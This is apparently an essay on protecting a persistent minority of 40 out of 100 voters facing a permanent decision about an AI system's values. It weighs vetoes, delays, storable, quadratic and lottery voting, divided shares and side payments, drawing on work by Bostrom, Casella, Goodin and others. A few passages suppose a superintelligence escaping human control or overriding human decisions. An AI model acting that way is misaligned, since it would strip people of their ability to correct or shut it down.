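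McGann's general argument is about the worst outcome a voter could be stuck with. She is stuck with an outcome if she cannot find enough allies to replace it. Each extra vote that a proposal needs makes it harder to find enough allies, so there are more outcomes she could be stuck with. Someone who did not know her future position and wanted to avoid the worst case should therefore choose majority rule.

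This works only if blocs can break up. In the original example, the 40 need 11 allies and never get them, so they can't overturn any decision under majority rule. Later votes must also be able to replace the outcome. A low threshold makes it easier to repeal a bad tax, but also to make a permanent mistake. McGann's argument therefore supports majority rule much more strongly for the first nine issues than for the tenth. But if doing nothing would lead to the permanent outcome, the argument applies again, because it is easier to get 51 people to agree to prevent it than 67.

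He also doubted that anyone can know what a supermajority rule will protect. The rule protects the wording of a law, but technology can change what that wording means in practice. When nobody could build a powerful AI system, it mattered little that a legal code did not mention AI training. The same omission now lets a company make decisions that affect everyone, although no legislature has voted for this change.

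#### Which minorities benefit?

Schwartzberg (2014), in *Counting the Many*, calls a supermajority threshold a blunt instrument because it cannot pick out the minorities that need protection. One of her examples comes from British Columbia, where a citizens' assembly spent months designing a new electoral system. In a 2005 referendum, the proposal won a majority in 77 of 79 districts and 57.7 percent of the total vote, but failed because it needed 60 percent. The threshold benefited everyone who preferred the old system, whether or not they were vulnerable.

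Powerful minorities may benefit most from being able to block decisions. Schwartzberg points to the filibuster, which lets US senators block most bills unless 60 of the 100 vote to end debate. Opponents of civil rights used it for decades. She also thinks that giving some people's judgments more weight is disrespectful to everyone else. But she accepts that a bias can be justified in a few cases, such as jury verdicts and the basic rights people need to take part in politics.

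Steven Levitsky and Daniel Ziblatt make a similar distinction in *When Should the Majority Rule?*. They would protect individual liberties and the democratic process from majorities, but let majorities win elections and pass ordinary laws. By this standard, a minority veto is hard to defend when it blocks a routine AI licensing law, but much easier to defend when it blocks a decision to give AI values that nobody could later change, because that decision would end the democratic process for most purposes.

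The political scientist Barry Weingast worries that such a narrow exception would leave powerful minorities too little protection, and that they may overthrow a democracy that threatens their vital interests. He gives the example of Chilean landowners who supported the military coup of 1973. Levitsky and Ziblatt reply that Denmark, Finland, New Zealand, Norway and Sweden place few limits on majorities and are among the world's most stable democracies. They suggest that welfare states and strong conservative parties have made losing less dangerous there. Their reply is convincing for ordinary laws, but it is weak evidence about a decision that could take nearly everything from the losers, because no majority in those countries has made one.

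Meyer-Resende (2026), in *What Institutions Truly Subvert Democracy?*, objects that Levitsky and Ziblatt's approach treats reasonable institutions, such as upper houses with equal seats for each state, as suspect just because they limit majorities. Levitsky and Ziblatt (2026), in *Guarding Against Minority Rule*, answer that they accept some such limits and are mainly concerned about partisan minorities that can systematically block or rule over majorities. The 40 would be such a minority if they could veto all ten issues, but not if they could veto only the tenth.

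### When people don't know whether they will lose

Majority rule is also biased toward the status quo. The economists Raquel Fernandez and Dani Rodrik showed in 1991 how a majority can reject a reform that would benefit most people. Suppose 51 of 100 voters would gain 5 each from a reform and the other 49 would lose 1 each. If everyone knew who would gain, the reform would pass. But suppose only 49 of the winners know that they will win. The remaining 51 voters know that two of them will gain 5 and 49 will lose 1, but not who will gain. On average, each of them expects to lose (49 − 10)/51, or about 0.76, so they vote the reform down, 51 to 49.

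If a government imposed the reform anyway, 51 people would discover that they liked it and vote to keep it. So voters may never try a reform they would have kept.

Voters can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose 20 people know they will each gain 5 from a reform. Of the other 80, 20 will each gain 5 and 60 will each lose 1, but again nobody knows who will gain. Each of the 80 expects to gain (100 − 60)/80 = 0.5, so all 100 vote yes. Once they see the results, they would vote 60 to 40 for repeal.

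If a reform can be repealed, this mistake doesn't last. The reform has to be attractive both before and after people know how it affects them, which favors the status quo. A permanent reform only has to be attractive before they know, so the bias can instead favor changes that most people come to regret.

A veto would not have helped, because nobody wanted to use one. Vetoes and supermajorities protect people who can tell in advance that they will lose, such as the 40, but not people who are mistaken or unlucky. A vote on superintelligence would probably include many people who are mistaken or unlucky.

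### The default for AI

The effect of a veto over AI depends on what happens without a decision. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, AP-NORC reported in October 2026 that 64 percent of US adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. Suppose 100 voters are divided the same way. Of these, 64 would slow AI down, 8 would speed it up, and 28 favor the present pace or have no opinion. Suppose also that every proposal needs two-thirds of the votes.

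| If no proposal passes | Voters need 67 votes to | People the rule helps |
|---|---|---|
| Development continues | Slow it down | Those who want speed |
| Development stops | Let it continue | Those who want to wait |

If development continues by default, a law to slow it down fails even with 64 votes for it and 36 against. The 8 enthusiasts need 26 of the undecided or satisfied voters to help them block it. If development needs permission, the 64 can refuse it, and 34 of them still could if the other 30 later changed their minds. The voting rule and the opinions are the same in both cases, but the first default favors people who want speed and the second people who want to wait.

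A group veto makes the effect stronger. If people who want faster development could veto regulation, 8 people could overrule 64. An equally small group that wants to wait could stop everyone else if it could veto permission.

The poll question was about the pace of AI, not any particular law, and many of the 64 might oppose a specific restriction. But the default in the United States favors development. Companies may generally build more capable models unless a law forbids it, and the filibuster lets 41 senators block most such laws. So requiring a supermajority for "major decisions about AI" would not be cautious if the requirement also applied to restrictions.

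### The cost of waiting

If development needs permission, vetoes delay it, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a great many people could die because of the delay. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who will die without surgery but might die sooner from the operation. About 170,000 people die every day, and a trustworthy superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

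Suppose the average person has 40 years left to live. If a superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would rise to about 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that launching the system kills everyone immediately. Launching increases life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so x must be below about 97 percent. If the system would add only 20 years of life, the limit falls to 33 percent.

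That compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. The average person has about a 1 in 40 chance of dying during each year of delay, before the benefits arrive, so waiting is worthwhile only while the risk is falling quickly enough. On these assumptions, if the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is about nine years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent. If it starts at 20 percent, the best delay is only about eight months.

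Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest once researchers can study the actual system. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is therefore to develop the system quickly and then pause before full use, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause usually lasts months or a few years.

Delay would harm some people more than others. Bostrom points out that those who are old, sick or badly off have more to gain from an early launch and less time to wait. So a veto that protects the way of life of the 40 from the AI system's values might take away the last hope of survival for an 80-year-old who doesn't care much about those values. If she could veto delay, the two vetoes would contradict each other, which is Rae's problem again.

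#### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation covers only people alive now. In his introduction to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that an overall judgment would have to include other important factors. One is the people who might live later. A ten-year delay would do great harm to people alive now but would hardly change how many people could ever live, whereas extinction would prevent all of those future lives.

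It also treats survival as success, though the 40 might survive under a system whose values they hate. Bostrom's formula can account for differences in quality of life. If the 40 would find each year only a tenth as good as a year now, the acceptable risk of extinction falls from 97 to 71 percent. The risk is still high because the formula gives them so many extra years. If they would find such a life not worth living, no risk is acceptable. An average over all 100 voters could hide this completely.

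The statistician Olle Häggström rejects the argument more sharply. In *full speed ahead*, he reads it as a case for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. That seems a fair reaction to the 97 percent figure, but less so to the later models, which often support a pause.

The best reply to Bostrom is that people can usually end a delay but cannot undo some deployments. If the 100 voters wait a year and regret it, they can launch the system then. But if they launch it and it escapes their control, or permanently enforces values that most of them come to reject, they cannot shut it down and try again.

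But the deaths during a delay are permanent too, and at the present rate there would be about 62 million in a year. In Andrae's terms, voters can repeal a delay but cannot reverse all its consequences. A veto can also make a delay harder to end. If launching needs 67 votes, 34 people can prolong the delay for as long as they like, even after everyone else has changed their minds. Bostrom lists several ways a pause could go wrong, including that a short pause might gradually turn into a permanent ban, that development might move into secret military programs, and that governments might need oppressive controls to enforce the pause.

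The reply therefore justifies treating launch and delay differently, but it doesn't justify a veto that lasts forever.

### Repairing the veto

#### Delay instead of refusal

One remedy is to let a minority delay a decision but not block it. Britain made this change in 1911, when Parliament took away the unelected House of Lords' power to permanently reject most bills. The Lords can still delay most bills for about a year. British democracy survived the change, although Lord Lansdowne had warned that the Crown, the Church and people's political liberties would no longer be safe.

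A one-year delay gives the majority time to notice a mistake and the minority time to find allies or negotiate. It would help any of the 60 who are unsure about the tenth decision. If all 60 are certain, they will pass the same decision a year later, and it will be just as permanent. Delay also has opposite effects under the two defaults. Postponing a launch for a year gives people more time to test the system, but postponing a safety law for a year lets a company launch before the law takes effect.

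#### Vetoes that expire

A veto could also weaken with time. Blocking a launch might take 34 votes in the first year, 40 in the second, 45 in the third and 50 after that. The 40 could then stop the tenth decision for two years, but no minority could maintain a ban forever. This works well for a veto over a temporary rule, because both sides can try again later. It protects less well against a permanent step, because the majority can wait for the veto to weaken and the 40 can't reverse the step afterward.

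Evidence would be a better reason than a date for ending a veto. Bostrom models a series of safety tests in which riskier systems fail more often. The best plan is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. A minority's veto could likewise lapse once a system had passed tests that both blocs chose in advance. However, the tests in Bostrom's model cannot reliably distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one. They also would not show whether the 40 could live with the system's values, so their veto over those values would need a different condition.

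#### Limits and reasons

Another approach is to limit vetoes to listed subjects, such as language, education and local boundaries in Macedonia. A list prevents some abuse, but a group can still use its veto on one subject as leverage over another, as happened in Cyprus. A list can also leave out something important. In Northern Ireland, unionists and nationalists came into dispute over a plan for a road linking Derry more closely to Dublin, and few people would have thought to put roads on a list of vital interests.

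McCulloch would let a minority block decisions on any subject, but would require more signatures and a stated reason. This seems sensible for AI, because nobody can list every decision that might turn out to be permanent. But requiring a reason restrains the signers only if someone can reject a bad one. If a court does that, its judges hold a kind of veto themselves.

#### A neutral default

The last fix is to choose a default that doesn't favor either side. Legislatures already choose defaults for budgets. If the US Congress doesn't pass a budget, much of the government shuts down, while in some other countries last year's spending continues. Each default gives a different side more bargaining power.

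No default for AI would be completely neutral, because stopping, continuing and continuing slowly all suit some people better than others. But voters could choose a default whose effects they can undo, as in the earlier proposal to ban permanent steps unless a supermajority approves them. Under that rule, companies could still do research and offer systems they can withdraw, and a safety law that a later majority can repeal would need only 51 votes.

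This is close to Bostrom's advice to develop quickly and deploy slowly. But if merely building a superintelligence could put it beyond human control, as Scher and colleagues fear, the default has to prohibit training. Voters would still have to agree on which step is the first irreversible one.

Under this default, the 40 could stop the 60 from permanently locking in an AI system's values without also blocking ordinary safety laws. They still could not get any of their own values adopted, because a veto only lets them reject proposals.

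## Can each group be guaranteed a share of control?

A guaranteed share is a fixed portion of decisions, votes or resources that a group controls regardless of what the majority wants. It would let the 40 put some of their own values into practice, which a veto can't do. The voters would have to decide what each group gets a share of and how large that share is.

### In proportion to what?

The simplest way to set each group's share is by its size, as in Lackner's standard, which would give the 40 four of the ten issues. Saunders thinks this is fairer than tossing a coin on each issue, which would give even a small minority about half the decisions.

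Brighouse and Fleurbaey would make power proportional to people's stakes instead. A person's stake is how much a decision affects her interests, not how strongly she feels about it. On this view, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in national elections.

They prove that if everyone votes in her own interest and each vote is weighted by the voter's stake, the option with the greater total benefit always wins. In the earlier case where the 60 would each gain 1 and the 40 would each lose 2, the weighted vote is 60 to 80, so the 40 win. Each option has a single total, so weighted votes can't form a cycle. The weights can also favor people who are badly off. If each weight is the change in the square root of a person's well-being, someone who would fall from 4 to 1 counts as much as someone who would rise from 9 to 16.

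Even if officials could measure stakes this precisely, they might still need a vote, because people often know how much someone has at stake without knowing which outcome that person wants. Residents beside a proposed road clearly have more at stake than people far away, but they may or may not want the road.

The principle is harder to apply to the tenth decision. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would measure stakes by a theory of justice, and the two blocs may disagree about justice. Everyone would also have a very large stake in an AI system that enforced one set of values on all 100 people. If those stakes are equal, the principle calls for equal votes, so the bloc of 60 wins.

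### Saving votes for what matters

Under storable votes, a system the economist Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005, everyone gets the same number of votes to divide among several issues, so voters can cast more on the issues that matter most to them. The side that casts more votes on an issue wins it.

Suppose each of the 100 voters has ten votes to distribute across the ten issues. If the 60 spread theirs evenly, they cast 60 on each issue. The 40 have 400 votes in all, so they can win four issues by casting 100 votes on each, or even six by casting 66 on each.

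The majority can concentrate its votes too. If the 60 know which four issues the 40 have chosen, they can cast 101 votes on each, win all four, and still have 196 votes for the other six. The 40 therefore have to be unpredictable. *Democracy for Polarized Committees* (Casella, Laslier and Macé, 2017) analyzes this contest as a version of Colonel Blotto, a game in which two commanders secretly divide their soldiers among several battlefields.

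If each bloc coordinates its votes and all issues matter equally, the best strategy for the 60 is roughly to cast a random number of votes between 0 and 120 on each issue, averaging 60. The 40 should skip a third of the issues at random and vote the same way as the 60 do, with a random number from the same range, on the rest. They then win half of the two-thirds they contest, or about 3.3 issues out of ten. This is a little less than their share of the population, but much better than winning none.

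Casella and her co-authors tested the game on 135 students, who each had four votes to divide among four issues. When a minority of two faced a majority of three, a 40 to 60 split, the minority won 33 percent of the issues. Minorities half the size of the majority won about 25 percent. Many students didn't follow the theoretically best strategies, but nearly all minority members saw that they had to concentrate their votes. Their choices were unpredictable enough that the minority would have won at least 16 percent of the issues even against a majority that responded perfectly to their overall pattern of play.

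Very small groups get no such protection. If each person has ten votes, nine people can cast at most 90 votes on one issue, so 91 people who cast one vote each on every issue will always beat them.

Storable votes also help a minority when some issues matter more than others. Casella, Palfrey and Riezman show in *Minorities and Storable Votes* (2008) that a minority can save its votes for the proposals that would hurt it most. It is most likely to stop them when the majority is saving its own votes for something else.

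In most of their experiments, a minority of two faced a majority of three on two proposals, and each person had two extra votes to use on either. The minority won between 22 and 26 percent of the time when its members cared most about the same proposal, but only about 15 percent when their priorities differed. In *Protecting Minorities in Binary Elections*, Casella, Ehrenberg and colleagues (2008) used data from student elections to estimate the effect of a single extra vote. A minority with intense preferences would have a 15 to 30 percent chance of winning at least one contest, and total welfare would usually rise when it won.

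Cumulative voting is a similar method for elections. Each voter gets as many votes as there are seats and can give several to one candidate. Casella, Guo and Jiang (2021) note in *Cumulative Voting Increases Minority Turnout and Representation* that US courts have recommended it as a remedy for minorities, and their laboratory experiment supports the prediction that it helps them. On a council with five seats, the 40 could cast 100 votes for each of two candidates, while the 60 could do the same for three. Each group would then have a proportional share of the seats, but the three members could still outvote the two on every decision.

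### Paying more for each extra vote

Quadratic voting also lets people express how much they care, but each extra vote on an issue takes more credits than the last. One vote takes 1 credit, two take 4, three take 9, and so on. Suppose everyone has 100 credits for the ten issues. If the 60 spend 10 credits each on every issue, they get about 3.2 votes each, or 190 in all. If the 40 spend 25 credits each on four issues, they get 5 votes each, or 200 in all, and win those four. They couldn't win five, because they would have only 20 credits each per issue, enough for about 4.5 votes each, or 179 in all.

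In *Democracy and Intensity of Preferences*, Casella and Sanchez (2020) tested storable and quadratic voting with Californians, using four proposals prepared for the state's 2016 ballot. Both methods let minorities win some of the votes, and compared with majority voting, both raised voters' total welfare and distributed it more equally. In simulations reported in an earlier version, *Storable Votes and Quadratic Voting*, quadratic voting did better on average than storable voting but more often let a minority win when the majority had more to lose.

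Quadratic voting also rewards collusion. Someone who casts ten votes on an issue herself must spend 100 credits, but ten friends can cast one each for a total of 10. A well-organized bloc can trade such favors to gain an advantage over people who vote alone. If voters paid with money instead of credits, the rich could also buy more votes than the poor.

### Drawing a ballot

Under lottery voting, the random draw of one ballot mentioned earlier, each option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote. Saunders thinks this gives people more reason to persuade one another than majority rule does. A minority that grows from 10 to 40 percent still loses under majority rule, but its chance of winning a lottery quadruples.

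The method could also let a handful of extremists win. Saunders suggests ignoring any option with less than 10 percent support and letting courts strike down unjust results. The 40 could still lose all ten issues, though the chance of that would be only about 0.6 percent. Losers might also demand another draw immediately, so he proposes protecting each result for a period that voters choose when they vote on the issue. Since anyone might be stuck with a result she dislikes, voters have a reason not to make the period too long.

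Each side has less reason to compromise, however, when it has a chance of getting everything it wants. Saunders defends lotteries only where majority rule would shut out a persistent minority and no option is terrible. He thinks they are more likely to be justified when the stakes are small, as when friends choose a restaurant.

### Why one permanent vote is different

If people vote on the tenth decision alone, they have no other decisions to save votes for. Everyone casts all ten votes on it, and the 60 win by 600 to 400. Quadratic voting gives the same result, since everyone spends all 100 credits on ten votes.

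The 40 still can't count on winning the permanent decision if it is part of a package with the nine ordinary ones. The 60 can make sure they win it by casting 401 votes on it, which would leave them only 199 for the other nine. The 40 could then expect to win about seven of those, but these victories might not mean much if the AI system later overrode them because of its values.

If the issues come up one at a time, each of the 60 might carelessly cast one vote on each of the first nine, leaving the group with 60 votes for the tenth. If the 40 had saved all of their votes, they would win the tenth by 400 to 60 and permanently impose their values on a majority that opposed them.

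A lottery carries the same risk openly, since it gives the minority's choice a 40 percent chance of binding everyone permanently. The expected number of people who live under values they voted against rises from 40 to 48. Repeated lotteries would be even worse if only one option were permanent, because that option would need to win only once. With 10 percent support, it would have an 88 percent chance of winning at least once in 20 draws.

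### Dividing what the vote is about

The voters could avoid much of this problem by not choosing one set of values for all 100 people. They might divide the territory, use separate AI systems, or share out the resources that people will control in the future.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's principle supports regional self-government, since the people who live in an area usually have the most at stake in local decisions. They see individual rights as the same idea applied to a single person. For example, what a person thinks is her own concern, so nobody else should have power over it.

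Suppose 30 of the 40 people in the minority live in the north with 10 members of the majority, and everyone else lives in the south. If each region chooses the values of its own AI system, 80 people get the values they voted for, up from 60. Ten people in each region still lose. They could move, but Brighouse and Fleurbaey warn against relying on a right to leave when people would lose a lot by leaving, and moving might mean giving up a job or living far from family.

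Communities that live side by side could each have their own AI system. Each system might teach the community's children and settle disputes among its members, much as religious courts in some countries handle marriage and divorce for their own members. But if parents from two communities separated and their systems gave different rulings on who should raise the children, the communities would need a common rule to settle the case.

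#### Sharing out the future

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill consider how groups with different values might divide the resources of space. Suppose most people want a future that is good by ordinary standards, while a smaller group wants the greatest possible total well-being. The first group could have the Milky Way and the second all the other reachable galaxies, which would give each group nearly everything it wanted.

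Trade could improve on the initial shares. Suppose the 100 voters divide 100 star systems in proportion to their numbers, so the 60 get 60 and the 40 get 40. If the 60 would be happy with ten systems near home, they could trade the other 50 for something they value more, such as the other group's land on Earth. The 40 would then have 90 systems.

Trade works best when groups want different places, want things at different times, or can use the same resources together. A group that cares about happiness and one that cares about wisdom could create a society of people who are both happy and wise. But if both groups want as many star systems as possible for incompatible purposes, they may gain little from trade and stay close to a 60–40 split. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect great wealth could make such limitless wants more common, because people whose needs are met may turn to goals they can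 always advance with more resources.

They mainly ask whether people could reach a nearly ideal future, not how to protect minorities, but their argument gives the 60 a reason to be generous. A group whose wants are easily satisfied might need only a tiny fraction of all resources, so giving it that fraction would leave almost everything for everyone else.

#### Threats and bans

Shares can also give groups the means to harm one another. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she threatens to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If Bob gives in, he loses part of his share. If he refuses and Alice carries out the threat, the result may be worse for him than if she had never had a share.

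Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that using even a small amount of resources to carry out threats could destroy most of the future's value, at least on views that give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones. People who refuse to make threats would also be at a disadvantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill think it is worth trying hard to prevent such threats, but they are not sure that all groups would accept a legal system that could do so, or that such a system would last.

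The majority could also ban what a minority values most. Suppose the 40 own 40 percent of the land and want it for religious communities. If the 60 can outlaw those communities everywhere, the 40 keep the land but lose their reason for wanting it. A guaranteed share therefore has to include some freedom to use it in ways the majority dislikes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also warn about concentrated power. The trade they hope for could include a moral minority as small as one person in a million, but only if its members have something to trade. If a few people control all the advanced AI before anything is divided, most groups may never receive a share.

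### Whose share?

Storable votes and lotteries treat voters as individuals, so nobody has to decide which groups exist. Dividing territory or resources among groups requires someone to decide this. If every group gets an equal share, the 40 can increase their share from half to two-thirds by splitting into two groups of 20. Making shares proportional to membership removes this incentive.

Somebody also has to control each group's share. If 25 of a group's 40 members always outvote the other 15, the group has a persistent minority of its own. It would help if each person owned one-hundredth of the total and could take it to another group, though she would still lose the neighbors and institutions she left behind.

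#### People and values that don't exist yet

If the 100 voters divide everything among themselves permanently, people born later will own only what the first owners choose to give them. Someone who develops values that no group held at the time of the division may have nowhere to put them into practice.

The voters could instead adjust the shares as groups grow or shrink, but this would reward groups for adding members. If the 40 could create 80 digital minds that shared their values, they could claim two-thirds of everything.

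Brighouse and Fleurbaey want future people's interests to count in proportion to their stakes. Since future people can't vote, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would have the whole electorate represent them, and they think it would be insulting to assume that today's voters don't care. This is reasonable for a budget, which later voters can change, but for a permanent division it would let the present owners decide how much to keep for themselves. Setting aside a large reserve for later generations would be safer, but the voters would need someone they trusted to protect it.

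#### Making the division permanent

A division of resources can itself become a lock-in. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the timing of a bargain can change its result, because people might be satisfied with modest shares today but want much more once they are rich. That is a reason to agree early, but people who do so know less about what they are giving up.

Shares could expire after, say, 30 years so that people could correct mistakes, but the majority of 60 could then refuse to renew the share of the other 40, so that share would no longer be guaranteed. As a compromise, the only permanent rule could be that everyone alive at each renewal gets a fair share. The boundaries and the groups could then change, but the voters would still have to agree on what "fair" means and stop the majority from changing the rule.

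### What cannot be divided

Some parts of the tenth decision, such as the risk of catastrophe, affect everyone however the voters divide the rest. If the 40 build a superintelligence in their own territory and it escapes human control, the 60 are in danger too. The total risk can also grow with the number of communities free to build such systems.

The principle that supports local control of local matters also supports common decisions about worldwide risks, because everyone has a stake in those risks and so should have some power over them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think the number of issues with worldwide effects calls for some kind of world government.

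Rules about force are also hard to divide. Two communities can have different school systems, but if both claim the same river, something has to settle the dispute. If each has its own AI army, the division may last only until one army becomes much stronger. If they share one, they have to agree on when it may act and whose orders it follows. The 40 could be guaranteed 40 percent of the votes in the project that builds the shared army, but they could still lose every decision.

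Finally, a share of control cannot satisfy people who think something is wrong wherever it happens. According to Moorhouse and MacAskill, people kill about 200 million chickens a day for food. Someone who believes this is a moral catastrophe would not be satisfied with a region where nobody eats chicken. The same would be true of people who think it is wrong to create digital minds that enjoy serving humans, if their neighbors were creating billions of them.

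The voters could keep the list of common rules short and let separate communities decide everything else, so that the 40 would have less to lose in any vote. But suppose the 40 want to ban a practice everywhere and the 60 want to allow it outside the 40's territory. No rule can satisfy both groups, because even a partial ban would fall short of what the 40 want. If the choice is permanent, the winners can only compensate the losers with something else.

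## Can a minority be paid for a permanent loss?

A side payment is money or another benefit that people receive in return for accepting an outcome they oppose, or as compensation for it. The economic case for side payments is that they can leave both groups better off. Suppose the AI system's values would be worth $10,000 a year to each of the 60 and impose a loss of $9,000 a year on each of the 40. The gains add up to $600,000 and the losses to $360,000. If each of the 60 pays $8,000 a year, each of the 40 receives $12,000. Each of the 60 is then $2,000 a year better off, and each of the 40 is $3,000 better off.

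Payments can also go the other way. If the values were worth only $3,000 to each of the 60, the 60 could not cover the losses of the 40. But each of the 40 could pay $6,000 to have the proposal dropped, which would give each of the 60 $4,000. Side payments can reflect how much people care, unlike a majority vote. However, the 40 can make these payments only if they have the money, and the prospect of being paid gives the 60 a reason to threaten harmful laws just to collect money for dropping them.

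### Agreed, imposed and hypothetical compensation

In the first example, the 40 might agree to take the $12,000. The 60 might instead outvote them and pay them anyway. Or the 60 might pay nothing and argue that the decision is still good for the group because they could have paid.

That last argument is the Kaldor-Hicks test, which the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed in 1939. As Feldman explains in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers so that nobody is worse off and somebody is better off. Kaldor's example was the repeal of the English Corn Laws in 1846, which harmed landowners and helped people who bought bread. He thought that whether to actually pay the landowners was a political question, not one for economists.

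Hicks was less comfortable with leaving losers unpaid. In *The Foundations of Welfare Economics* (Hicks, 1939), he wrote that economic progress had usually happened without compensation and had left "a roll of victims". He didn't think losers should always be compensated, but he wanted economists to consider each reform together with a way to compensate for the harm. According to Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999), the economist Vilfredo Pareto had argued in 1894 that compensation should count only if somebody actually pays it.

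The test can also give contradictory results, as Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose one plan gives the 60 two schools and the 40 one clinic, and another gives the 60 one school and the 40 two clinics. The 60 care more about schools and the 40 about clinics, but each bloc would rather have one of each than two of the same.

If the group switches from the first plan to the second, the 40 gain a clinic. They could give it to the 60, who would then have one of each, and the 40 would be no worse off than before. So the switch passes the test. Switching back also passes, because the 60 gain a school and could give it to the 40. For a permanent choice, whichever plan was not yet in force would pass the test.

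One defense of not paying losers is that everyone gains over a long series of such decisions. *Harming Irreparably*, a critique of the Kaldor-Hicks test, finds this defense inadequate, and it clearly fails for a fixed bloc. Suppose all ten issues had the same gains and losses as the first example. A voter who won six and lost four would be $24,000 a year better off, but a member of the 40 who lost all ten would be $90,000 a year worse off.

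### A loss without a price

Suppose one of the 40 would not accept any sum, because the AI system would stop her from teaching her religion to her children. The other 39 lose $351,000 between them, so the 60 could offer her the remaining $249,000 a year, but she would still refuse. Because her loss has no dollar figure, we cannot calculate a total loss to subtract from the gains. The legal scholar Gary Lawson, quoted in Organizations and Markets' *Department of “Duh”* (2010), points out that one person who sincerely cannot be bought is enough to defeat the Kaldor-Hicks test.

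The 60 can no longer defend their plan by saying that everybody could gain. The economic argument doesn't show that they must give it up, but they would need another reason for it, such as the fairness of the vote.

Economists could avoid the problem by asking what she would pay to prevent the loss, not what she would accept in return for it. If she has only $5,000, her answer can't be more than that. But they would then count her loss as small just because she is poor.

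Some people who say no sum would compensate them may be bluffing. When the Roskill Commission studied sites for a third London airport, it asked residents for the smallest sum that would compensate them for moving. Eight percent said they would not move at any price. The economist Ezra Mishan suggested that a good interviewer might have got them to name a sum, perhaps £5 million, but he thought it possible that no sum would be enough for some people.

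### Replacing means or changing ends

The philosopher Robert Goodin thinks the residents who refused meant instead that money could not replace lost friends. In his view, they would probably have admitted that £5 million would make them better off in some sense.

Goodin (2010) argues in *Theories of compensation* that there are some things a society may not do to people even if it compensates them. To explain why, he distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation, such as an artificial leg for someone who has lost a leg, helps the person pursue the same ends as before. Ends-displacing compensation, such as a Mediterranean cruise for someone whose husband has died, offers satisfaction of another kind.

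Many economists would see no important difference if both kinds of compensation left the person equally satisfied. Goodin replies that it is wrong to force people to exchange one set of goals for another, even if they end up just as well off. A man who sells his neighbor's house without asking and gives her the money can't excuse himself by saying that the price was excellent and that she would have accepted it. Even an irreplaceable painting may be sold, but only if the artist who owns it chooses to sell.

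If the AI system's rules took farmland from the 40, similar land elsewhere would let them go on farming. If the rules ended the teaching of their religion, $12,000 a year could buy them many other things but could not replace that teaching. Goodin would still want the 60 to pay, since some compensation is better than none, but he denies that the payment would make it legitimate to impose the loss.

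He accepts that there might still be good enough reasons to adopt such policies, including building the airport. The 60 could likewise say that they won a fair vote, but not that their payment leaves the 40 with no grounds for complaint.

### Trading across moral views

Sometimes both sides can get more of what they value without putting a price on it. *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes trades that are possible because people have different moral views. In one example, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a charity that opposes gun control, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports it. Their gifts would roughly cancel out. Both support Oxfam, so they agree to give it the $2,000 instead, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

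*Gains from Trade through Compromise* (Tomasik, 2013) applies the idea to a race to build the first AGI. One side wants to preserve wild ecosystems, and the other wants to end the suffering of wild animals, even if most habitats disappear. Each has a 50 percent chance of complete victory, so if that victory is worth 100, each side's expected value is 50. But the two sides could agree to remove the animals the ecologists care about least, such as many insects, and keep some of every species. If each side values this compromise at 60, both do better than they could expect to by racing.

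The terms of the bargain depend on each side's power, as Tomasik acknowledges. If the ecologists have an 80 percent chance of winning, one standard method of dividing the gains gives them about 88 and the other side about 34.

The tenth vote is harder because the 60 are certain to win. They expect 100, so they have no reason to accept a compromise that gives them less. Under the formula Tomasik uses to illustrate the trade-off, though, raising the losing side from 0 to 10 would lower the winners only from 100 to 99. The 40 could trade for that concession if they had something the 60 valued more, such as land or skilled work.

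If the decision needed 67 votes, the 40 could block it, so they could also trade their consent. A veto can mean that the 60 need the 40 to accept the compensation before the decision is made, instead of imposing it on them.

Ord warns that each side must also trust the other about what would have happened without the deal. The 60 could announce harsher values than they really wanted, then charge the 40 for milder ones they had always meant to choose.

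### When an offer of money backfires

Some people react to such offers with outrage. Ginges, Atran and colleagues tested this in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007) with 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Everyone opposed the compromises, but some also said that no benefit to their people, however great, could justify them. These people, who treat the issue as a sacred value, made up 46 percent of the settlers, 54 percent of the students and about four-fifths of the refugees.

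The researchers randomly gave each person one of three versions of a hypothetical peace deal. Among settlers, for example, one group read that Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank. A second group read that the United States would also pay Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years. A third read that, instead of the payment, the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

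The added benefit reduced opposition to the deal among people who did not treat the issue as sacred, but increased anger and support for violent resistance among those who did. A promise of peace and prosperity backfired in the same way as money.

Symbolic concessions had the opposite effect, cutting the odds of intense anger among the students roughly in half and the odds of strong support for violence among the settlers by about three-quarters. People did not think these concessions made the deal more likely to succeed, so greater confidence in the deal doesn't seem to explain the change.

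Earlier laboratory studies, mostly of American students, had suggested that people give up supposedly sacred values if offered enough. Atran and Axelrod's *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts those volunteers with its random samples of people involved in the conflict. This makes the results more relevant to the 40, but the deals were still imaginary, and people might behave differently if offered a real one. Only about 90 of the settlers who treated land as sacred read each version.

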